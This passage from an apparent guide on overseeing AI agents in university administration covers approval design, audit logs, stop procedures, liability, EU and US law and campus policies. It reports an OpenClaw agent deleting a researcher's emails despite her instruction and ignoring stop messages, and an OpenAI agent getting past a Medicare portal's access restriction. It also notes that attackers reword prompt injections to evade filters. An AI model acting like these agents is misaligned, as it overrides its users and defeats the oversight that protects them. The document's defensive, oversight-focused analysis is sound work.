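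The schemes give less guidance on how to classify a particular action. In IMDA's list, writing to a database is a significant step and deleting one is a critical step, but most office actions fall between the two. IMDA illustrates each of its risk factors with examples instead of thresholds. The Forum tells organisations to fit agents into the risk categories they already use, which is sensible for a bank but less useful for a grant office that has none. The Forum adds that a check need not involve a person, because fixed software rules can do some of the checking.

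A case study in version 1.5 describes how Dayos, which sells AI automation, decided which IT requests need a person. The company scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, proposes fixes for another 30% that an engineer must approve, and does not handle the remaining 10%. A reviewer checks a sample of the automatic work every two weeks.

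Dayos classes "access requests" as fully reversible and puts them in the automatic tier, but puts "permission modifications" in the tier that the agent may not touch. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, since granting access usually changes someone's permissions. Granting access is also only partly reversible, because the person may copy the files before it is revoked. Having the user confirm the agent's proposal is a weak check on an access request, since that user is presumably the one who wants the access.

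### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to refuse a request as well as to approve it. The Forum recommends time limits for escalation that match the agent's speed, but a limit is safe only if an unanswered request counts as refused. If the grant agent asks at 2 a.m. to add a recipient to an email, the email should wait until a reviewer can answer in the morning.

Reviewers need the expertise to judge the decisions they are given. A grants officer can judge whether a cost is eligible, but she may not know whether a script is safe, so someone in IT should approve changes to the agent's tools. The grants officer also needs real authority to refuse. If a senior professor can complain that she held up an application, and nobody thanks her for catching a mistake, she will learn to approve by default. It also helps if the person who reviews the budget isn't the one whose project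 it would fund.

The reviewer should be able to check the agent's work against evidence the agent did not write. For example, she can compare the salaries in a budget with the salary scale in the finance system. If she reads only the agent's summary, she may miss a mistake that the summary repeats.

The approval itself has to travel by a route that the agent's conversation cannot alter. Suppose the agent writes in the chat, "Send the draft to our partner?", and the officer types "yes". The actual call might also include the accountant, and the word "yes" does not show what she agreed to. A safer arrangement works like this:

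1. The harness holds the call and copies the recipients, text and attachment directly from it, without asking the model to describe them.
2. It shows them on a page outside the conversation, where the officer signs in.
3. Her approval covers that exact call. If any detail changes, the software asks again.
4. The agent receives the outcome but has no way to write an approval itself.

*Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) compared the published security designs of four enterprise platforms, from Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon and Google, against three conditions for human approval. The approval had to travel outside the agent's environment, use a channel the agent could neither read nor change, and require a separate proof of identity. All four platforms offered ways to ask a person, but none met all three conditions, because approvals passed at least partly through the agent's own session or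 context.

Mouzouni relied on documents and did not attack the platforms, so his survey does not show that an agent could forge an approval on any of them. He also works for an AI company and was proposing his own design. The platforms may have changed since April. A second proof of identity would be excessive for most of the grant agent's requests, but it makes sense for final budget approval. Before buying a product, an office could ask the vendor to change a recipient after approval and check whether the software requests approval again.

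### What an interface can add

Most agents show a log of what they did, but a full log can be too long to read and a short summary can leave out a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this problem with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

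In the first study, people used the ordinary log while the agent carried out tasks. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising finished tasks. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summary types, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

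For the last study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the matching parts of the log. They compared this interface with the ordinary log on tasks where half the answers were wrong:

| Measure | Ordinary log | Linked requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
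| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy is too small to mean much with 12 participants, and the time saving is also uncertain. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying. One possible cause is that the researchers marked requirements as complete whenever the agent's log listed them as complete, so incorrect entries still got a green tick. Participants could also redo the task in a browser, which may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces.

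A list of assumptions could still prompt an officer to check the salary scale. The review page could show "Salary scale used: 2025–26" with a link to the file. The software should take the year from the file the agent opened, because the agent might report the year it meant to use. The green tick should appear only after the officer has opened the link.

### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

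A good interface helps only if the officer still knows how to build a budget. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise agents gradually lose the skills they need to supervise them. The agent does the ordinary work, so people get less practice and lose track of the details. They are then least prepared for the rare case when they have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983, calling it one of the ironies of automation.

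Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often use approvals as a sign that an agent is working well. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals could produce agents whose summaries are smoother and harder to question, which would lead people to check even less.

The first part of this argument is plausible, but the evidence for agents is thin. Much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and from developers' accounts of their own work, including Dhanorkar's interviews, which Passi helped to analyse. The feedback loop is a prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as potential. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must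 authorise while keeping track of the whole plan.

Their remedies include deliberate friction, which makes a person think before approving. For example, an officer could write down the staff total she expects before the software shows her the agent's figure. Comparing the two would probably expose a badly wrong budget, but this takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. Friction therefore suits the finished budget better than each new email, since officers would soon find a way round a question asked 50 times a day.

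Training addresses the loss of skill more directly. Each officer could prepare one budget per funding round without the agent, which would keep her in practice and give the office something to compare with the agent's work. Rotation brings fresh attention, but it can remove knowledge that a reviewer needs. An officer who joins halfway through an application won't know that a partner has just changed its accountant. In a small office, rotating people between applications may work better than rotating them within one.

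The office could also plant known errors, such as a wrong salary scale, to test whether reviewers catch them. The Forum recommends similar exercises. If officers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. The rate for real errors may be lower, because people look harder when they know errors are there. The software must remove every planted error before a budget goes out. Managers should not use the results to rank staff, or people will start looking for the tests instead of checking the budgets.

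Another reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that people should make fewer decisions and choose them better. They partly agree, since their own list includes limiting what needs approval and reviewing actions in batches. Suppose an agent takes 50 actions, each with a 0.5% chance of error. An error could cost £1,000 in each of five actions and £20 in each of the other 45. If an officer reviews all 50 and catches 13.6% of errors, the reviews take £50 of her time and save about £4 on average. If she reviews only the five large ones, and the lighter load raises her catch rate to 60%, she saves an average of £15. This would be worthwhile even if each careful review cost £2, or £10 in total.

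The higher catch rate is an assumption, although people seem to pay more attention when requests are few. Cutting the number of decisions also doesn't help with lost skill, and may make it worse, because the officer gets even less practice. The grant office probably needs both the short list of decisions in its table and officers who regularly build budgets themselves. The hours for those budgets should come out of the time the agent saves, or officers will stop building them in the first busy funding round.

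## Recording, stopping and answering for an agent's actions

Some mistakes will get past even well-chosen approvals. If a partner rings the grant office about an odd figure in a budget, the office has to find out what the agent did, stop it from doing more, repair what it can and establish who is responsible. How well it does this depends largely on what its systems recorded before anyone noticed the problem.

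### A usable log entry

An entry in an audit log should identify who asked for the action, which agent and version took it, under what authority, what the agent had read, what it changed and who approved it. Two entries for the grant agent might look like this:

| Field | Editing a salary line | Emailing the partners |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 March, 11:20 | 10 March, 14:06 |
| Who asked | Officer 27, for application 118 | Officer 27, for application 118 |
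| Agent and version | Grant agent, settings version 14, with the model and connector versions | The same |
| Authority | Officer 27's delegation of 2 March; permission to edit this draft | The same delegation; the rule for standard emails |
| What it had read | Salary scale for 2025–26; the funder's call | Draft budget, version 2; partner list, version 5 |
| What it changed | Line 12, from £43,050 to £41,200 | Six messages sent, with the mail server's number for each |
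| Who approved | Nobody; the permission rules allow it | Officer 27 at 14:05, for this exact text, attachment and list of recipients |

The finance system and the mail server, not the agent, should supply the record of what changed. Recording the model version matters because a vendor can replace the model at any time, and the office may need to know whether a run of errors began when the model changed.

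The record of what the agent had read is probably the most useful part of each entry. The agent had opened last year's salary scale before it edited line 12. The office can search for every entry that lists the same file and find the other budgets with the same mistake, including any that an officer has already accepted. The same record would help the office trace the cause of a leak.

Blocked requests belong in the log too, because three refused attempts to email an unknown address may be the only sign of an attack. *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an opinion column from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, also recommends recording every action an agent takes, not just its prompts.

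A log can also fail without anyone noticing. OpenAI (2026) reports that it set one configuration value wrongly while splitting up a service in November 2025, and audit entries for part of its developer platform disappeared. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and no alarm was set for a drop in the number of entries. OpenAI opened an incident only on 19 February, after customers reported the gap. To catch such a gap sooner, the grant office could have a program make one harmless change each day and raise an alarm if no entry appears. It could also compare the number of emails in the log with the number the mail server sent.

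### What close recording costs staff

A log of the agent's actions also records the activity of the people who use it. It can show when an officer starts work, how long she spends on each approval and what she types to the agent, which might include personal details such as why she needs an afternoon off. Managers may be tempted to use the log to monitor staff. But officers who know that someone times their approvals can leave the page open for a minute before clicking, so the recorded times may not show how carefully they checked.

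The office can reduce the intrusion without losing much evidence. The entries above identify staff by number and documents by name and version, so a reader needs separate permission to look up the person or open the file. If the log copied the documents' contents instead, it would become a second store of salary data that anyone maintaining it could read. But a reference is useless once somebody deletes the document, so the office has to keep old versions as long as it keeps the log.

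A common technique is to store a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which can later confirm that the file has not changed. This works well for a long document, but a hash of a single salary hides it poorly, because anyone who knows the method can hash every plausible salary and see which one matches.

Data-protection law in the EU and the UK requires an employer to have a specific purpose for such records and to keep only what is necessary for it. The office might keep records of changes and approvals until the funder can no longer audit the grant and, after a few months, delete what officers typed. Before switching the agent on, the office should tell staff how long it will keep each kind of record and who may read the log.

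### Stopping an agent

In early 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted emails without waiting for her approval. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue believes that her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its conversation and lost her instruction in the process.

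When an OpenClaw agent was deleting a Meta AI safety researcher's emails, she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it carried on. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, it stopped only after she ran to the computer it was using and killed all its processes. Her messages had reached only the model, but killing the processes stopped the harness.

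Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that readers told Yue that OpenClaw treats a plain "stop" as a built-in command. If they were right, she could have stopped the agent from her phone but didn't know how. The agent later wrote her rule into a memory file that survives condensing. That makes the rule harder to lose, but removing the agent's permission to delete would have been safer.

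Yan observes that once an agent is running on its own, a person may intervene too late. An office therefore needs a stop procedure that any officer can start at once, without finding the agent's owner:

1. *Block new calls.* The harness or gateway refuses everything the agent requests from that moment.
2. *Revoke its access.* The IT department cancels the agent's refresh tokens and API keys. An access token may keep working until it expires, which is why the block comes first. An agent that acts every five seconds could take another 600 actions in 50 minutes.
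3. *Halt queued work.* Scheduled emails, jobs that the finance system has already accepted, tonight's mailbox check and any other agents working on the task can all continue after the agent itself has stopped.
4. *Save the evidence.* Someone copies the conversation, the log and the agent's memory before anyone restarts it.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems. If it has emailed only three of the six partners, those three will have a different budget from the rest, so the stop page should list unfinished actions. A stop on the day of a deadline could also make the university miss it, unless an officer can finish the application by hand. Only the owner should be able to restart the agent. The INFORMS column recommends regular drills that measure how long a stop takes, and Yue's experience suggests including someone who has only a phone.

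### Undoing and making amends

Stopping the agent leaves its earlier changes in place. The simplest repair is to restore last night's backup, but this also erases everything staff have done since. A narrower method is to use the log to undo the agent's changes, starting with the latest. If line 12 still contains the agent's figure of £41,200, the software restores the earlier £43,050. If an officer has since changed the line to £44,000, the software leaves it alone and prompts her to decide. The office must also check where the wrong figure went, because correcting the draft does not correct a report that another department made from it.

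Yue's emails were probably easier to recover than her alarm suggests. The agent told her that it had trashed and archived them, and mail services usually let users restore emails from both the trash and the archive. The mail service's records would show whether the agent had reported its actions correctly.

When an action cannot be undone, the office needs what software engineers call a compensating action, a later step that offsets the earlier one. For example, the office can send the six partners a corrected budget, or withdraw an application and resubmit it before the deadline. If a partner has received a researcher's salary, the office can tell the researcher and ask the partner to delete the figure, but the partner will still know it. A person should approve each of these steps, because an agent that misunderstood the original task might also misunderstand the correction.

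In its table of the agent's actions, the office can also record how to reverse or compensate for each one, so that nobody has to work this out during an incident.

A leaked salary may also be a personal-data breach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK GDPR, an organisation must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. It can send the details in stages, so an unfinished investigation does not justify a delay.

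### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health-insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. When the portal refused it some information, it found a way past the restriction. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that it reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. The government called the impact minor. The slow response is more instructive, and emails and text messages released on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes, make it possible to measure each delay:

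| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | About eight weeks |
| From that record to OpenAI's email of 10 September | 29 days |
| From the email's arrival to someone seeing it | Nearly 36 hours |
| From the email's arrival to the portal going offline | Five days |
| From the email's arrival to the prime minister's office hearing of it | Nine days |

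OpenAI found the access only when it reviewed billions of past test and training runs. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, had not found it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the access might never have been discovered without his company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

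OpenAI explained the 29 days by saying it was "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A short, provisional notice in August would have let Services Australia close the portal and preserve its records four weeks earlier, though checking first has a benefit, since many mistaken warnings would teach agencies to ignore them. By the time the email came, 84 days had passed, and an organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's account. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to notify people even when it has only partial information.

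Part of the delay occurred in Australia. OpenAI had written to a public address for security tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. Services Australia then rated the incident's impact as "low", and nobody told the country's AI Safety Institute until a ministerial aide pointed out that people would ask when the institute had heard. A university that publishes a security address could easily be as slow to respond, so someone should check that inbox at weekends and know whom to call.

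The political response has moved faster than the published findings. On 12 October the parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate rapid review. Several outlets, including CNA in *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, reported that Australia would make incident reporting mandatory. According to the more precise account in EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review asks officials to *consider* reporting rules. It creates no duty and sets no start date.

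The government plans a bill in 2027 that would also create an AI regulator, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. Until then, AI companies can largely decide whether to report such incidents. The investigation was also meant to find out why government systems had missed the access, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported in September. The government released the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so the public still doesn't know why the systems missed it.

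Nobody has yet settled whether OpenAI broke the law. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The review calls on officials to consider a new offence of failing to prevent such conduct, which would avoid the difficulty of proving what a company intended when its agent acted unprompted.

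### Who answers

Inside the university, people should answer for the decisions they made. The officer answers for the task she delegated and for what she approved, provided the approval page gave her the facts. The agent's owner answers for its permissions, its rules and the version in use. If the agent extends a researcher's contract because nobody removed its write access to the personnel system, the owner is responsible, even though an officer started the run. Senior managers answer for whether the officer and the owner had enough time to do their work properly. Disciplining an officer for missing one bad request among hundreds would be unfair, since most people in her position would miss it, and it would encourage her colleagues to hide their own mistakes.

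Outsiders normally don't have to work out which of these people was at fault. An employer is generally liable for what its staff do in the course of their work, and an early Canadian ruling took a similar approach to software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$800, including interest and fees.

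This ruling is weak authority because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave wrong information, whereas an agent can make a commitment, such as accepting a partner's price by email. A partner who reasonably believed that the office had authorised the email might be able to hold the university to that price, whatever the agent's permissions were. The office can lower this risk by telling partners at the outset that only an officer can agree terms.

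Whether the university can then recover its loss from the vendor depends mainly on the contract. Software contracts commonly make the customer responsible for checking output and cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees. If the agent costs £12,000 a year and a fault loses the university a £400,000 grant, such a cap would limit recovery to 3% of the loss. The EU's revised product-liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals for harms such as injury and damaged property, so they would not cover the lost grant.

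A large vendor is unlikely to remove its cap for one university. It may be more willing to agree to terms that cost it less:

- notice of any incident within a fixed number of hours, to a named contact, even if the facts are incomplete;
- logs that the university can export and keep after the contract ends;
- warning before the vendor changes the model, the default permissions or the way approvals work;
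- help with stopping the agent and investigating what it did.

A separate, higher cap for data breaches is also worth asking for. None of this would have helped Services Australia, which was not OpenAI's customer in this matter. People and organisations whose systems an agent accesses without permission have to rely on the general law.

### When an office agent becomes high-risk in EU law

The EU's AI Act has no category for agents. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the duties depend on an agent's field of work, what it does to the outside world and whose rights it affects. The same product can therefore fall under different rules in two offices, and can move from one set of rules to another when an employee makes a new kind of request.

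A general-purpose agent that drafts budgets, files messages and writes to partners is outside the Act's high-risk rules. Its vendor may still have to make sure that people dealing with the agent know it is an AI system, and the GDPR still covers any personal data. The high-risk list includes recruitment, decisions about promotion or dismissal, and monitoring staff performance. In education it covers systems intended to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. Applied to the grant office, this gives:

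| Use of the same agent | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Drafting a budget and emailing it to partners | Not high-risk |
| Ranking applicants for a research post on the grant | High-risk, as recruitment |
| Ranking applicants for a funded doctoral place | High-risk, as admission to education |
| Rating officers' performance from the agent's log | High-risk, as staff monitoring |

The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks. An agent that only sorts applications into folders might qualify, but one that profiles the applicants would not, because profiling people in a listed field always counts as high-risk.

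An organisation that uses a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it introduces the system at work. It must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If it finds a serious incident, it must inform the provider and the authorities.

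A university that repurposes an ordinary office agent could face many more duties. Under the Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which include risk management, technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system complies. A recruitment panel could trigger this by asking the office agent to rank 80 applicants, without anyone in the legal department knowing. It is not fully clear when these duties apply, because the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

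Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including education and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Act can also apply to a British or American university if people in the EU use the system's output.

The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a general right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, some contracts and decisions authorised by law, but even then people can usually ask for a human to reconsider. The rule could apply if the grant agent dropped a researcher from a budget and her job ended as a result. The UK relaxed its version in 2025 and now allows more such decisions with safeguards, but it kept tighter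 limits on those that rely on sensitive data such as health records.

A decision can still fall under the European rule on automated decisions even if a person clicks "approve". Regulators expect the reviewer to consider the evidence and to have the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An agent's ranking of job applicants could be treated the same way if the hiring panel nearly always follows it.

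California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone raises the question of how much human involvement is enough. A manager who dismisses someone after reading only the agent's recommendation has technically taken part in the decision. A log of what she opened, how long she spent on it and whether she had ever rejected such a recommendation would help to establish whether she made the decision herself. However, employers should be reluctant to monitor staff this closely, so an office might reasonably keep such a log for dismissals but not for routine emails.

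## Agents in university administration and research

The grant office's controls depend on the university knowing who its staff are, which accounts they use and what software their departments have bought. Many universities have only a rough idea of these things, for reasons that predate AI.

### Why a university is a hard case

Departments, schools and campuses buy their own software. University of California campuses can make their own agreements for ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and many were building local agent systems by October 2025, according to minutes from the university's Academic Senate (2025). Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines* argue that the University of Pennsylvania should set the policy on agents, because everyone there uses the same login system but Wharton, its business school, can bind only its own people.

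One person can also hold several roles. A doctoral student may teach undergraduates and work on a grant, so an agent that uses her login may have access to her own marks, her students' marks and a research budget.

Turnover can also leave accounts open after people leave. A university with 24,000 students on three-year degrees loses about 8,000 each summer, and if it fails to close 1% of their accounts, 80 stay open. Guest researchers and lecturers hired for one course are harder to track, since the personnel system may have no end date or no entry for them. They also tend to use their own laptops, where the university cannot stop an agent from running.

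Some universities keep student records in systems that predate OAuth. If such a system has no connector, an agent can work in it only through somebody's signed-in session. Raymond Todd Blackwood, president of QuickLaunch, which sells identity software to universities, describes an advising assistant that changed a student's course registration at 2:14 a.m., which the system logged as the student's own action although the student was asleep. Blackwood names neither the university nor the vendor, so his account is an illustration rather than evidence. An agent using the student's login would, however, produce the same record.

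Academic freedom limits what a university's central offices can impose. They have less power over how a historian searches an archive than over which software finance staff use. UC Riverside's Academic Senate asked the campus's AI council to keep giving faculty a central role when the university buys AI tools for academic use.

Students may also have more to lose from a leak than a company's customers do. UC's graduate-student council, UCGPC (2026), cites a hack of online teaching tools such as Canvas, a platform for managing courses, assignments and marks. The hack exposed student information and disrupted teaching during final exams. The council also warns that, while universities are under political attack, easy access to student data could harm international, undocumented and politically active students.

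### What universities have put into use

Many of the "agents" on campuses follow steps that somebody wrote in advance. Jisc, the UK's digital agency for colleges and universities, runs Copilot agents that answer common questions about procurement, personnel and data protection. Jisc's *An Agentic AI Primer* (2026) classes these agents with assistants and workflow tools. It reported in January that sustained, successful use of more independent agents was still hard to find.

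Admissions offices have the clearest cases of routine use, though these too may be fixed workflows. According to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*, Syracuse uses AI to do the first review of transcripts, put grades on one scale and draft a short summary of each applicant. Georgia Tech uses it to review transcripts and transfer credits, and Penn uses it to check that applications are complete. Syracuse says that people make every admission decision, and Penn describes its use as administrative, not evaluative.

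Measured results are scarce. Georgia Tech's tool has cut the time spent on transfer credits to "a fraction", but there is no exact figure to check. Syracuse tested its system on past applications with personal information removed, and says it did so carefully, but it has not published an error rate.

Edith Cowan University in Australia handles about 70,000 applications a year. Its system compares each applicant's documents with the course requirements and recommends a decision. iTnews' *Edith Cowan University is building AI into its admissions process* reports that staff review uncertain and complex cases, and that the university hopes eventually to make offers with no human involvement, though it has set no date. Checking every application for three minutes would take 3,500 hours a year, the work of about two full-time staff. If the university automated every decision, a 1% error rate would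 give about 700 applicants a year the wrong answer.

Most claims that agents are routinely used in advising and financial aid come from vendors. Element451 (2026) says its agents have held 5.6 million conversations for universities and colleges, and reports 11.4 times growth in a year. These figures are evidence of use, but they do not show how often students got the right answer. Blackwood says another company's agents work in financial-aid offices, but again names no university.

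Other projects are at an earlier stage. The University of Birmingham plans to build all its agents on one central platform, and gives raising IT support tickets as an example task. Bentley University, in Massachusetts, has been developing agents for students and staff, according to EDUCAUSE's *Are We Ready for AI Agents on Campus?*, the abstract of a September 2026 conference session. None of these accounts describes an agent that prepares grant applications, so the invented grant office goes beyond the published examples.

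### What the policies require

The share of American institutions whose acceptable-use policies cover AI rose from 23% in 2024 to 39% in 2025, according to a survey by EDUCAUSE, the American association for technology in higher education (reported in EdTech Magazine, 2026). Only 9% of respondents thought their institution's security and privacy policies were adequate for the risks of AI.

Rules on agents specifically are newer and differ a good deal. Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* recommends separate service accounts for agents where feasible, while the University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* assumes that an agent uses its user's account. The University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, an advisory from June 2026, steers staff towards one approved product. The University of San Francisco's *ITS AI Hub* forbids staff to link university systems to outside AI platforms at all. Applied to the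 grant agent, the policies would probably work out like this:

| Source | Identity and access | Review before use | The grant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton | Connectors behind the university login; never a person's signed-in session | Risk and contract review above low-risk data | Works only in systems with an approved connector |
| Stanford | Separate account where feasible; read-only unless writing is essential | A risk tier and a deployment category | Asks before each email |
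| University of Kansas | Copilot Studio with a university account | IT review, and a documented review for official work | Cannot operate an open session in the finance system |
| University of Vermont | The user's account, with access cut to what the task needs | Approved tools and a seven-question checklist | Cannot edit budgets unsupervised |
| University of Birmingham | Tools on the central platform, within the user's own access | Approval of any tool that can write | Read-only until approved |
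| University of San Francisco | No link to outside AI platforms | Approved tools only | Banned if it runs on an outside platform |

Wharton's text on sessions is proposed wording for a Penn policy and is not in force. Birmingham wants a person to approve the riskiest actions somewhere other than the chat window. The big enterprise platforms in Mouzouni's comparison did not separate approval from the chat in this way. Birmingham is too optimistic in saying that cleaning and filtering text can prevent prompt injection, because attackers get past such filters by rewording their text.

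Several policies hold users responsible for whatever their agents do. Vermont treats an agent's actions as the user's own, and the University of Alaska Anchorage's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standard* does the same for unapproved tools that a user authorises. Wharton also holds users accountable, but concedes that a typical user, even with training, cannot reasonably judge which controls are appropriate. If that is right, whoever approved the settings should share the responsibility.

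Sector bodies have mostly raised questions about agents without settling them. Jisc's *Agentic AI Roundtable* (2026) reports agreement that institutions need a clear position on whether an agent may act as a user. It suggests that narrow service accounts might be the more cautious choice, but leaves the decision to institutions. EDUCAUSE published ethical guidelines for AI in June 2025 and plans to hold a symposium, *Agents Everywhere*, in January 2027 on how agents strain identity and access management.

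The University of California (UC) combines shared guidance with local rules. Its *Tools and Resources* include a risk-assessment guide with questions for suppliers. UC Berkeley sorts data into four protection levels, which determine what staff may enter into generative AI. These levels help determine what an agent may read but give little guidance on what it may change. UC ANR, the university's agriculture division, lets staff use a language model to draft code for public research but does not allow Claude Code for this purpose, because an agent would have greater access to the user's computer.

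Some universities have published formal rules for non-human identities, meaning the accounts and keys that software uses. The University at Albany's *Service Account Standard* requires such accounts to have an owner, and Wharton's guidelines set out how agents should sign in and how administrators revoke their access. Blackwood claimed in a May 2026 column for QuickLaunch that no university had published such rules, but his search covered only the previous two weeks, which was too little to support the claim. He may still have been right that such rules were rare, since neither the Albany nor the Wharton document is clearly dated before May, and the Kansas, Vermont and Guelph guidance is all dated later.

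The same two-week search found no verifiable launch of an agent beyond the pilot stage at any university. Blackwood believed that at most a handful of institutions had an agent with a documented scope and a quarterly access review. In a later column, he lists several products "already in production" in higher education.

### Student records

The US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) protects education records, which are records about a student that the university or someone acting for it maintains. Staff with a legitimate educational interest may see them without the student's consent. A contractor may too, if it does work that staff would otherwise do, handles the records under the university's direct control and uses them only for that work. Insight Into Academia's *AI at Work* points out that the law makes no exception for AI. A vendor's agent can qualify under a suitable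 contract, but an adviser's personal chatbot account cannot, because the university does not control it.

FERPA also covers employment records when a person holds the job because she is a student. When the grant agent looks up the salary of a doctoral student who works as a research assistant, it may therefore be reading an education record, even though the figure comes from the personnel system.

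Wharton's scheme, for example, lets a commercial agent without a university contract read only low-risk data. An agent under contract may read moderate-risk data, but it may read student records only if it keeps no copies. No agent may read high-risk data. The ban on copies is another reason for the audit log to identify records without reproducing them.

The GDPR covers both students and employees, so the distinction matters less there. The university needs a contract that limits the vendor to acting on the university's instructions, and it must assess the risks in advance if a new use is likely to endanger people's rights. The university also cannot freely reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. OpenAI's *Hello Education. Meet Agents* proposes an agent that combines attendance, online activity, advising notes and support history to identify students who may need help.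 A student who told an adviser about a bereavement might not expect the note to be used this way, even if staff decide what to do next.

Data that passes between organisations is even harder to manage. In a scenario imagined by Jisc, a student's own agent collects evidence for the Disabled Students' Allowance, a UK grant for study costs related to disability. The university's agent verifies the evidence, and Student Finance processes the claim. If medical details were lost or misdirected, three organisations would have to compare logs. Each would also need a lawful reason to handle health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other personal data.

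Students can ask to see their records, and the university must normally respond within a month under the GDPR or 45 days under FERPA. Those records could include an agent's summary of the student, so staff should correct or delete a bad summary.

### Research, peer review and ethics

Researchers often hold data that belongs to somebody else, such as a company's unpublished designs or a hospital's patient records. *Generative AI Tools in Research*, from the UC-managed Berkeley Lab, forbids researchers to enter confidential data into commercial tools not covered by an agreement the lab has negotiated. A university's contract with an AI vendor does not by itself permit researchers to share a hospital's records with the vendor's tool, because the hospital's agreement may name the people allowed to read them and mention no outside service.

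Professors who review for journals or funders receive other people's unpublished ideas by email. An agent that summarises a professor's inbox could pass those ideas to an AI company, even if it does not help write the review. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications. Professors can prevent such disclosure by keeping review work in a folder or an account that the agent cannot open.

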